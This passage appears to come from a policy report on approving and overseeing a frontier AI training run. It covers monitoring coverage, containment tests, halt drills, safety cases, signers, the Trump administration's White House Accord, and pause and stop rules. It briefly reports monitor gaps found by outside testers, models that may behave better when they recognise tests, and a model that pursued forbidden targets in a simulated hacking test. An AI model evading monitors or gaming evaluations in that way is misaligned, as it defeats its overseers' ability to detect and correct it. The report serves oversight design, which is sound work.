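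One way to verify monitoring coverage before the run is to try to start an unmonitored job and see whether the system blocks it. It is harder to verify that the monitor will detect misbehavior. A developer can test it with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but even if it catches all of 300 test cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 1 percent (the upper limit is estimated as 3 divided by the number of trials). This estimate holds only if real misbehavior resembles the test cases. Outside testers have found gaps in the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*; METR, 2026).

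Isolation raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found weaknesses, so the exercise is worth doing. But a developer can run this test only with models it already has, and the environment is meant to contain a more capable one. If the models find no weaknesses, that is only partial evidence that the environment is secure, and it becomes weaker as the forecast gap between the old model and the new one grows.

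### A tested way to halt the run

The developer can stage a halt on the real cluster with a pilot model, so reviewers can see whether it works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for each stage of development. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

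People take much longer to decide to stop the chips than the 35 seconds needed to carry out the order. Under rules it announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone gives the order. A useful drill would plant an incident at three in the morning and time the response until the last chip stops.

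The drill should also cover every copy of the model. A company may be training one copy while it evaluates others and uses still others to write training data. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a tool called Control Room, introduced in November, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants staff to be able to identify whatever a misaligned model has contributed to, such as data it generated or answers it graded. Otherwise they could stop the model but keep training its successor on its output.

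Under OpenAI's guidelines, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This resembles a nuclear reactor's automatic emergency shutdown more closely than a human order does. Reviewers can test it by sending an alert and telling everyone to ignore it.

### Tests with staff and computing set aside

A plan to test the model during training is of little use if the testers are busy or have no chips. Reviewers should ask who will run the tests, when, and on which reserved machines. For example, reserving 2,000 chips for a week at each of the four checkpoints in the earlier forecast table would cost $3.7 million at the October price, about 1 percent of the cost of the run.

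The dates depend on how much a model may improve between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the intervals set by company policies as of 2025, which were measured in effective compute to account for better algorithms. OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the developer last tested a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP and its algorithms have not changed, the doubling rule would require tests of the new model on days 29 and 58. The fourfold rule would require a test only on day 58, and the sixfold rule would require none.

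All these arrangements can be in place before the run, but it is less certain that the tests will detect the abilities they are meant to detect. Campos and colleagues want evaluators to aim for an upper estimate of a model's abilities and to work as hard to bring them out as a real attacker would. Reviewers can ask for a rehearsal in which a second team spends several more weeks working on the previous model. If that team gets far better results, the planned tests are too weak.

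### Doing the risk work before the final run

Safeguards have to match the abilities a model will have, which nobody knows for certain before training. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, propose that a developer plan for this by first setting a risk tolerance, such as a 1 percent yearly chance of a given amount of damage. The developer then pairs each measurable sign of danger, usually a test score, with the measured safeguard strength it must have once the model reaches that score.

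A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose *n* criminal groups a year seriously try to use the model for a major attack, the model makes each attempt succeed with probability *u*, and safeguards block a fraction *m* of attempts. For small values, the yearly risk is about

$$R = n\,u\,(1-m)$$

If *n* is 5 and *u* is 2 percent, the developer needs to block 90 percent of attempts to keep *R* at 1 percent. If the next model raises *u* to 10 percent, the developer needs to block 98 percent. A developer whose safeguards blocked only 95 percent in testing would face a yearly risk of 2.5 percent, so it would have to improve them or limit the model's capabilities. Campos and colleagues note that in practice companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so they mainly have to adjust capabilities.

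One argument for finishing most safeguard work before the final training run is that strong containment takes a long time to build. Staff also face less pressure to cut corners when they work well ahead of a release deadline, and the safeguards are ready if a model causes trouble during training.

OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the point about containment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model has what the company calls a Critical capability, even if there are no plans to release it. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, which was already in development, might have reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of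 Astra jobs to more secure systems. A developer that had forecast the capability could have built those systems before any jobs needed them.

Such planning still depends on weak forecasts of dangerous abilities. The inputs to a risk calculation are also mostly expert guesses, and Campos and colleagues concede that test scores are still hard to link to real harm. If *u* could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the required blocking rate ranges from 80 to 99 percent. Building for the upper end is the cautious choice, but it is expensive and may prove unnecessary. Even so, a developer that has done the calculation knows what result would make its safeguards inadequate, and reviewers can hold the developer to that standard.

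Some safeguards can't be built before the model is trained. Developers can build isolated systems and filters in advance and try them on earlier models, but they have to train each model to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent, a rate no reviewer could have relied on before Astra was trained.

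### The written argument

The last document in the file should be a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call this a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star." 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the document should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. A different member of staff then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the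 argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply.

Such a document can argue that the model will be unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards will contain it if it tries, or that it will not try. Before pretraining, the first claim rests on forecasts and the second on attacks by weaker models. There is almost no evidence at that stage for the third. OpenAI, for instance, had to train Astra before it could test whether the model would go after forbidden targets planted in a simulated hacking test without the usual safeguards. Astra did so in none of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, all of which require an existing model.

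The argument before pretraining therefore has to be conditional. Anthropic made such an argument in August 2026, when it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Reviewers mainly have to decide whether the conditions are specific enough for somebody to notice when they fail. For example, "We will maintain strong security" is too vague, but "No tool-using job will run without a monitor" is specific enough because a single unmonitored job would break it.

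OpenAI's requirement applies to reinforcement learning, when a pretrained model already exists, so reviewers can test what the model knows and use it, under close watch, to attack the training environment. A developer planning the 58-day run could get permission for pretraining based on a conditional argument, then submit a revised argument before letting the model act as an agent. The second review would add little delay if it happened while engineers were still preparing the training tasks.

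### A checklist for the 58-day run

The list below covers the 58 days of pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. The last column shows each item's status on the day before pretraining begins. Any item that can't yet be verified needs a date for its missing check, and most of those dates should fall before reinforcement learning starts. Later sections explain who should verify each item and what happens if one fails during the run.

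| Condition | What reviewers should see | Status before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs | Results from the full run's software, with a registered loss forecast | Verifiable now |
| Data and code | Automated checks, and a filter that catches planted documents | Partly verifiable |
| Chips | Burn-in records and enough spares | Verifiable now |
| Restart | A timed recovery from a checkpoint on the real cluster | Verifiable now |
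| Weights safe from criminals and staff | A failed attempt to steal a dummy file, and a short access list | Verifiable now |
| Weights safe from foreign states | Testing with government help | Not yet verifiable |
| Isolation of agents | Attacks by people and by the strongest existing models | Partly verifiable |
| Monitoring coverage | A system that refuses to start an unmonitored job, and a budget for monitoring | Verifiable now |
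| Monitoring accuracy | Detection rates on past incidents and planted attacks | Partly verifiable |
| Halt | An unannounced night drill that stops every copy | Verifiable now |
| Test schedule | Named staff and reserved chips for days 6, 14, 29 and 58, and for reinforcement learning | Verifiable now |
| Strength of the tests | A rehearsal on the previous model, repeated by a second team | Partly verifiable |
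| Safeguards for the forecast abilities | Working containment, built for the upper estimate | Partly verifiable |
| Abilities below the upper estimate | Tests of the pretrained model, then of the finished one | Not yet verifiable |
| The model's own restraint | Tests during and after reinforcement learning | Not yet verifiable |
| Written argument | Specific conditions, a dissent report and the team's reply | Partly verifiable |

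## Who should sign

The day before the run starts, reviewers can fully verify only seven of the 16 conditions on that checklist. Someone has to decide whether the other nine are good enough to start the run. That person could be anyone from the researcher who designed the run to a government official with no firsthand knowledge of the cluster.

### What a signature does

A signature makes one person answerable for a statement. If a halt drill is later found to have missed half the copies of the model, everyone can see who vouched for it. Responsibility is less clear when a meeting approves something, because each person who attended may remember relying on someone else's judgment.

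The statement has to be specific enough for someone to check whether it is true. "Approved" means little more than that the signer did not object. A person who skipped the drill will hesitate to sign a statement such as "I watched the drill on November 3, and the last chip stopped 41 minutes after the planted alert." The Navy's SUBSAFE program applies the same principle by refusing to accept a supervisor's assurance as evidence.

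Anyone whose signature is required can also refuse to sign, and the run can't start until the others persuade them. An adviser who objects has to persuade the decision-maker instead, as the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger failed to do. The right to refuse does little if the chief executive can immediately replace a reluctant signer, or if not responding by a deadline counts as consent.

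### The candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of the run | Interest in starting it | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Very high | Strong, as it is the lead's own project | Can withdraw the request |
| Chief executive | Mostly second-hand | Strong, because of revenue and rivals | Complete inside the company |
| Safety officer or committee | High | Moderate, through salary and often shares | Depends on who can overrule or dismiss them |
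| Board committee | Low, mostly from briefings | Moderate, through duties to shareholders | Can overrule the chief executive |
| Outside auditor | Moderate, depending on access | Low, apart from hopes of being rehired | None without a contract or law |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially high | Low | None without a contract or law |
| Government official | Low at first | No financial interest, but possible political pressure | Complete if the law requires permission |

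The people who know most about a proposed run are usually also the ones who most want it to happen. Having spent a year on the pilots, the research lead knows where they went wrong and badly wants to see the full run. The lead should therefore sign the request to vouch for the technical facts, but someone else should grant permission.

A board committee can overrule anyone in the company, but its members may meet only a few times a year and usually learn about a run from the executives who want it. They are better placed to settle a dispute between informed people than to find a fault those people have missed.

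Embedded evaluators are the main exception to the pattern. They are outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff, so they could learn nearly as much as an employee without owning shares or having spent a year on the project. If government officials signed instead, the regulator's certification board would need legal powers as well as expertise.

### Who decides now

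Anthropic gives the clearest account of its decision-makers. Under its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks of the company's models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for "any downstream deployment or development plans." The officer also approves relevant development and release decisions. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, and does not specify who can dismiss the officer.

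Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision afterward, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body the company set up to help keep it to its public mission. The report needs approval from both only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This exception is sensible because executives could use that argument to justify almost anything, and they have a commercial interest in believing it.

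These rules don't make the start of a training run a separate decision. The regular reports cover released models and some that the company uses internally, and the 58-day run could begin and end between two reports. If staff began using a much riskier model in the meantime, Anthropic would have 30 days after recognizing the risk to publish an analysis, and in its next regular report it would review whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review that models go through before internal deployment, so the company also checks at that point, when the model already exists.

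According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It may also pause at any other time. The July version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on December 2, kept these terms.

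The choice of signer matters more under the looser rule. The chief executive and the officer used to apply a condition the company had set in advance, and an outsider could in principle tell whether they had done so. Now they have to judge how far ahead the company is and how careful its competitors are, partly from information no outsider has.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, including whether to accept any remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision. The advisory group also approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies. OpenAI has more recently required safety documents before a frontier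 reinforcement learning run continues. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a launch gate, but it doesn't cover pretraining.

Google DeepMind leaves the matter to company governance bodies. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they review the argument for safety before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level," the point at which it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

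None of the three policies requires a safety approval specifically for starting a pretraining run. Someone at each company must approve the spending, but the policies attach no safety conditions to that approval. METR found that eight of the 12 policies included conditions for halting development. These conditions usually depend on what a model can already do, so they're better suited to stopping the next run than the one that produced the model.

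*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

A chief executive can choose to pause his company's work, but if the pause depends only on his judgment, he can also end it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up. The decision was costly for a company that sells access to models, but it applied to release rather than training.

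### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page document commits the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team and then an independent auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process.

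The document had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists what they agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

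The Accord applies to training, but none of its four layers requires permission before a run starts. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the first layer requires monitoring "during training and deployment," including controls to keep models from hacking into systems. A company that trained agents without monitors would therefore break its promise. The auditor assesses whether controls are working, and the board committee receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. A company could begin the 58-day run on January 2 with its new team and auditor in place, before either had examined anything, and still meet every deadline.

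Enforcement is also weak. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

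The Accord could make a launch gate much easier to set up. By the end of January each company should have a safety team, an auditor and a board committee, which are three of the signers the gate would need. The Accord could add one sentence to its minimum standards, such as "No run above 10^26 FLOP begins until the internal team has confirmed in writing that its monitors work." This would put very little burden on a company whose monitors did work.

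### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In a fall 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators with "employee-like access," and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not anyone else did. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and he wants legislation to include them too.

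This kind of access would be very useful before a run. Reviewers who depend on a launch file see only what the company chose to put in it. An evaluator with a desk and a login could read the engineers' complaints about a faulty monitor, sit in on planning meetings and notice that the halt drill used a cluster with none of the usual traffic. Nobody at OpenAI would have put the agents' message board in a launch file, but someone whose only job was to look for such problems might have told the company's leaders about it.

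However, access doesn't give the evaluators the power to block a run. Anthropic's July policy leaves development decisions with the chief executive and the officer, and gives no outsider a vote. Unless their contracts give them more authority, the evaluators can stop a run only by convincing someone who has the power to stop it.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports are in a similar position. Anthropic must use at least one when a report covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor their organizations can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on Anthropic's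 conduct. Their public comments give them some influence, but the comments come late. If the example run started on the day they received the report, it would be more than half finished by their deadline. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a stronger outside check would need auditors who can see training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions, and who can interview staff. They would also choose their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's. At present, developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

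The proposal has four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Auditors who sign before a run today should therefore state which facts they observed directly and which came from the company, so that their signatures don't give false comfort.

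Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. For a launch gate, an auditor's approval of the monitoring on 100,000 chips would not cover 150,000. If the company changes its plan the week before the start, the auditor must sign again.

### One accountable signer

Having everyone sign the same broad statement, "The run is safe to start," would be the simplest way to include all these people, but it can make each signer less careful. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* was still right that any one of the groups signing off should be able to stop development.

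Suppose a single reviewer who feels fully responsible has an 80 percent chance of catching a serious fault. Five reviewers share the job instead, and each assumes that the others have looked closely, so each has only a 25 percent chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches the fault is

$$1-(1-0.25)^5\approx 76\%$$

The five reviewers are slightly worse at catching the fault than the one, and much worse if they all read the same summary and it omits the fault. The percentages are invented, and real reviewers may not relax that much, but the calculation shows how extra signatures can add nothing. After an accident, each signer can also blame the other four.

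A better design makes one signer accountable for the whole decision and has several others, any of whom can refuse, each confirm a narrower part. For example, only the head of security signs for the attempted theft of the dummy file. The accountable signer can refuse even if everyone else has agreed, but must take anyone else's refusal to the board committee before going ahead. The Department of Energy's procedure for reactors is partly similar, since one official authorizes the start after a review team has reported.

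The accountable signer should probably be the chief executive, who controls the budget and the schedule and so can pay for another week of repairs instead of just demanding them. A safety officer in that role would be accountable for resources that other people control, and would give the chief executive someone to blame. But the chief executive usually has strong reasons to start the run, so the other signers' right to refuse is essential, especially the safety officer's. Only the board committee should be able to dismiss that officer or override a refusal.

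Adding signers also adds mistaken refusals. If seven signers each have a 5 percent chance of refusing a sound run, the chance that at least one does is about 30 percent. If resolving such a refusal takes three days and idle chips cost $6.6 million a day, the expected cost is about $6 million, or 1.6 percent of the cost of the run. A company can reduce this by collecting signatures while another job is still using the chips. Mistaken refusals would be a bigger problem if signers could refuse for any reason, because a disagreement about whether AI development should slow down could then hold up every run indefinitely.

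### Insiders and outsiders

Employees know more than outsiders, but refusing to sign can cost them a lot of money. Suppose an executive owns $20 million in company shares. Refusing would delay the run by six weeks and, the executive expects, lower the share price by 2 percent, a personal loss of $400,000. If the run caused a serious incident, the shares would lose half their value, or $10 million. An executive who thought only about money would sign unless the chance of an incident was above 4 percent. This calculation leaves out most of the harm, which would fall on people who own no shares.

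Most people don't decide this way, and many safety staff took their jobs because they worry about AI. But money is only one of the pressures, because an insider who refuses to sign also disappoints colleagues who have worked on the run for months. Companies could reduce the financial pressure by paying the safety officer a fixed salary with no shares or launch bonuses, though good candidates might then take a different job.

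An outsider on a fixed fee loses much less by refusing than an insider does, and can refuse too often. People will blame an evaluator who approved a disastrous run but will rarely notice one who held up a harmless run, so refusing is safer for the evaluator's career. It would help if evaluators who refuse had to say what evidence would change their minds, because the company could then gather it.

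Auditors usually depend on the company they judge for their pay and for future work. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Embedded evaluators may also become too friendly with the staff they work with every day. Replacing them every year or so would limit this, but would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful.

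The best signer depends on the item. Outside signatures are most valuable for items such as a halt drill or an attempted theft, because an outsider can watch and tell whether it worked. Only someone who knows the training recipe can judge whether the loss forecast allows for a change in it. An insider should sign items like this, with a second insider arguing the other side, as in OpenAI's dissent reports.

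### Signatures for the 58-day run

The table below applies these choices to the example. The signatures cover only pretraining. Before reinforcement learning begins, everyone would sign again, with new evidence about isolation and monitoring.

| Signer | What the signature asserts | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | "The pilots used the full run's software. I have registered the loss forecast and listed every fault I know of." | The request does not go forward. |
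| Head of security | "The hired team failed to steal the dummy file. I have listed the thieves we may not be able to stop." | The company fixes the weakness and repeats the test before the first checkpoint exists. |
| Head of computing | "The system refused to start an unmonitored job, and the night drill stopped every copy." | Engineers make repairs, then run a new drill without warning. |
| Safety officer | "The safeguards match the upper estimate of the model's abilities. Testers and chips are reserved, and the team has answered the dissent report." | The run waits. Only the board committee can set the refusal aside, with written reasons. |
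| Embedded evaluator | "I saw everything I asked to see, and I know of no important problem missing from the file." | The start moves back 72 hours, and the evaluator speaks to the board committee without executives present. |
| Outside auditor | "I observed these tests myself on these dates. For the remaining items, I relied on the company." | The company corrects the record or repeats the test. |
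| Chief executive | "I have read the file and the dissent report. I accept the remaining risk and will answer for this decision." | The run does not start, and nobody else may sign instead. |

The board committee does not normally sign, so that it stays free to judge disputes. If it sets aside a refusal, every member who voted to do so signs the reasons, and the embedded evaluator and the auditor receive a copy. The committee can't set aside a failed test of the halt system or of monitoring coverage. After such a failure, the company has to fix the fault and test again.

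The evaluator's 72-hour hold is a compromise between a veto and a right to comment. It costs at most about $20 million in idle chips, roughly 5 percent of the run's cost. That is low enough for a company to accept in advance, and the hold gives directors time to hear from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive. If the committee always sided with management, the hold would be useless, and the evaluator would need either a veto or the right to make the objection public.

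## Whether approval has force once the run is underway

The signers approve a forecast, because there is no model to examine when they sign. By day 46, four-fifths of the way through the example run, engineers have a model and may learn something that would have led the signers to refuse. The run may continue anyway, partly because people mistakenly treat money already spent as a reason to go on, and partly because stopping does save less money the later it happens.

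### The sunk-cost error

Money that can't be recovered is a sunk cost, and it should not affect the decision to continue. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested how people treat such costs. In the study, 240 business students played a company's financial vice president. Half of them chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research, then read that it had either prospered or declined over the next five years. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after learning that another executive had made the first. The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

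| | Division declined | Division prospered |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Another executive made it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students who had picked a declining division gave it 39 percent more money than students who had inherited one. Staw concluded that the first group was trying to justify its original choice.

The finding has held up only partly. Most early follow-up studies agreed with it, but Białek and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2021. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022 when they studied whether a change of responsibility reduces the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

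Staw's students escalated after bad commercial news, whereas a dangerous result in training will often be good commercial news, because the model is more capable than anyone expected. The people in charge would then have no failure to justify, but they would not want to give up the success. Still, the experiment is some reason to have a person who did not approve the start decide whether the run continues.

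### Why stopping gets harder to justify

Even a developer that ignored sunk costs perfectly would have less and less reason to stop. Suppose a bulk discount brings the cost of the example run down from $381 million to $350 million, or about $6 million a day, and the finished model would be worth $500 million. Let *V* be that value, *C* the full cost and *f* the fraction of the run already complete. Abandoning the run makes sense if the expected harm from finishing it is greater than

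$$H^{*}=V-(1-f)\,C$$

Expected harm is the cost of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, added together.

| Day | Share complete | Left to spend | Expected harm that justifies abandoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $350 million | $150 million |
| 6 | 10% | $315 million | $185 million |
| 14 | 25% | $262 million | $238 million |
| 29 | 50% | $175 million | $325 million |
| 46 | 80% | $70 million | $430 million |

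Suppose tests on day 46 put the expected harm at $300 million. Nobody should have approved the run with an expected harm that high. But the developer can now get a model worth $500 million by spending another $70 million, so finishing the run still yields a net gain of $130 million after subtracting the expected harm. An executive who also wanted to recover the $280 million already spent would continue until the expected harm reached $710 million. It is rational for the limit on expected harm to rise from $150 million at approval to $430 million on day 46, but the further rise to $710 million is the sunk-cost error.

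The calculation assumes that the developer counts all the harm. A developer that bore only a tenth of the harm and ignored the rest would start the run unless the total harm exceeded $1.5 billion, and on day 46 it would finish unless the total exceeded $4.3 billion. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want the limits settled before launch, when the developer has least to gain by going ahead. A fixed limit will sometimes stop a run that was worth finishing, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to look for trouble early, while stopping still costs little.

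The threshold also depends on how the company pays for its chips. If it had paid the full $350 million in advance and had no other use for the chips, stopping would save nothing, and the threshold would be $500 million from the first day.

### Pausing costs much less than abandoning

Because engineers can resume a run from a checkpoint, a five-day pause costs only about $30 million if the chips stand idle. If the chips do other work worth 80 percent as much as the run, the loss falls to about $6 million, plus about $250,000 for each hour spent restarting. Finishing the model five days late costs another $7 million if it loses 2 percent of its value for every week of delay.

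Abandoning the run on day 46 means giving up $430 million, the value of the model minus the $70 million needed to finish it. That is about 14 times the cost of the pause with idle chips. A warning sign can therefore justify pausing a run even when it is much too weak to justify abandoning it.

For example, suppose an odd test result on day 46 suggests a 5 percent chance that the finished model would cause $2 billion in harm, and a 95 percent chance that it would cause none. The expected harm is $100 million, less than the $430 million the developer would give up by abandoning the run, so it shouldn't abandon the run. But suppose five more days of testing would show whether the model would cause the harm. If it would, the developer would abandon the run, avoiding $2 billion in harm and giving up $430 million, a gain of $1.57 billion. Five percent of that is about $79 million, well over the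 $30 million cost of the pause. On these figures, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 2 percent.

Real tests rarely give such a clear answer. The checkpoint also still exists after a pause, so someone could steal it or staff could start using it. Anyone who pauses a run because the model itself looks dangerous therefore has to restrict access to the checkpoint files too.

### Permission for one stage at a time

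The signers can grant a permission that expires. They might authorize only the first 5×10^25 FLOP, which the example run would use up on about day 14, and the run would then stop unless someone renewed the permission. The research lead would have to persuade the evaluator to let the run continue, whereas under open-ended permission a worried evaluator has to persuade busy executives to interrupt a run that seems to be going well.

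The company can enforce the limit through its scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, by giving the run only enough computing for the current stage. This works only if the research lead can't raise the allowance. A developer that rents its chips could also rent them in portions, so that stopping early still saves money. The supplier would probably charge more for short commitments, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't have this option.

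Each renewal would be a hold point like those in a reactor's climb to full power. The natural dates for renewal are days 6, 14, 29 and 58, when the test schedule already has checkpoints. At a strict hold point, the chips sit idle until testing is finished, which costs $42 million a week. Weeklong holds on days 6, 14 and 29 would cost $126 million, more than a third of the price of the run.

At a looser hold point, training continues while testers examine a copy of the checkpoint, and the scheduler stops the run if nobody has released the hold by a deadline. But the test results then describe an older version of the model. If testers take a week over the day-6 checkpoint, the model has had more than twice as much training by the time they report, compared with about a quarter more if they take a week over the day-29 checkpoint.

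Looser hold points seem good enough for most of pretraining, because the model only predicts text and takes no actions. The main danger during the delay is theft, which the security measures should already cover. Strict hold points are easier to justify during reinforcement learning, when the model uses software tools and could misuse them during every extra hour of training. A strict hold on day 58 would also cause little delay and leave few chips idle, since engineers would probably still be preparing the next stage and other jobs could use the chips.

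### What testers can learn partway through

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members test for dangerous abilities. They mainly use three methods.

| Method | What testers do | What a reassuring result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Compare the new model's scores with those of an earlier one | It is weaker than a model already judged safe |
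| Bottleneck assessment | Test for a skill that attackers lack, such as laboratory technique | The model can't supply the missing skill |
| Threat simulation | Have novices attempt a harmless version of an attack, with and without the model | The model barely improves their success rate |

Developers often move from one testing method to the next as models become more capable, and the same order suits a training run. Suppose the developer's last approved model used 5×10^25 FLOP. If the training recipe hasn't changed much, the new model should be roughly as capable as the old one by day 14. Until then, a quick comparison of the two may be enough to release a hold point. After that, the new model is likely to be stronger, so testers would need to look for bottlenecks on day 29 and prepare a threat simulation for the end of pretraining.

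Early tests can be falsely reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testers may learn little from the benchmark scores of a model that has not yet had fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to particular tasks. A model trained only to predict text, if asked to plan a cyberattack, may continue the question instead of answering it. Testers would have to briefly train a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions, then test the copy. This takes time and still gives only a rough idea of what the model could do after full reinforcement learning.

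Threat simulations take even longer, since testers must find and supervise volunteers. The developer should recruit them before the run starts, because no one will want to leave 100,000 chips idle during recruitment. The Forum also advises separating the testers from the development team.

### Stop rules

Hold points catch problems only on scheduled days. For the days between, the developer needs stop rules, conditions written down beforehand that oblige staff to halt the run. A useful rule also states what must happen before the run can restart. For the example, the list might be:

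| Event | Immediate action | Needed before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls below its expected band | Pause and test the checkpoint | A new forecast that the signers accept |
| A score for a dangerous ability passes the upper estimate | Pause | Working safeguards for the higher score |
| Someone copies a checkpoint without permission | Pause and cut outside connections | A known cause and a repeat of the theft test |
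| The halt system fails a routine check | Pause by hand | A successful halt drill |
| A hold point passes its deadline | The scheduler stops the run | The missing signature |

A list like this will cause some false alarms. If each of the five rules has a 10 percent chance of halting a sound run for five days, the expected cost is $15 million, about 4 percent of the budget. A developer that finds this too expensive can make the rules less sensitive, but it should do so before the run, because rules it can change after they are triggered don't really bind it.

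Pausing a run should be easier than restarting it. An engineer on the night shift should be able to halt the run without waking anyone, but restarting it should require the signatures that the rule specifies. Embedded evaluators could keep their 72-hour hold after the run starts, at a cost of about $18 million. Abandoning the run is a much bigger decision and should stay with the chief executive and the board.

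### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

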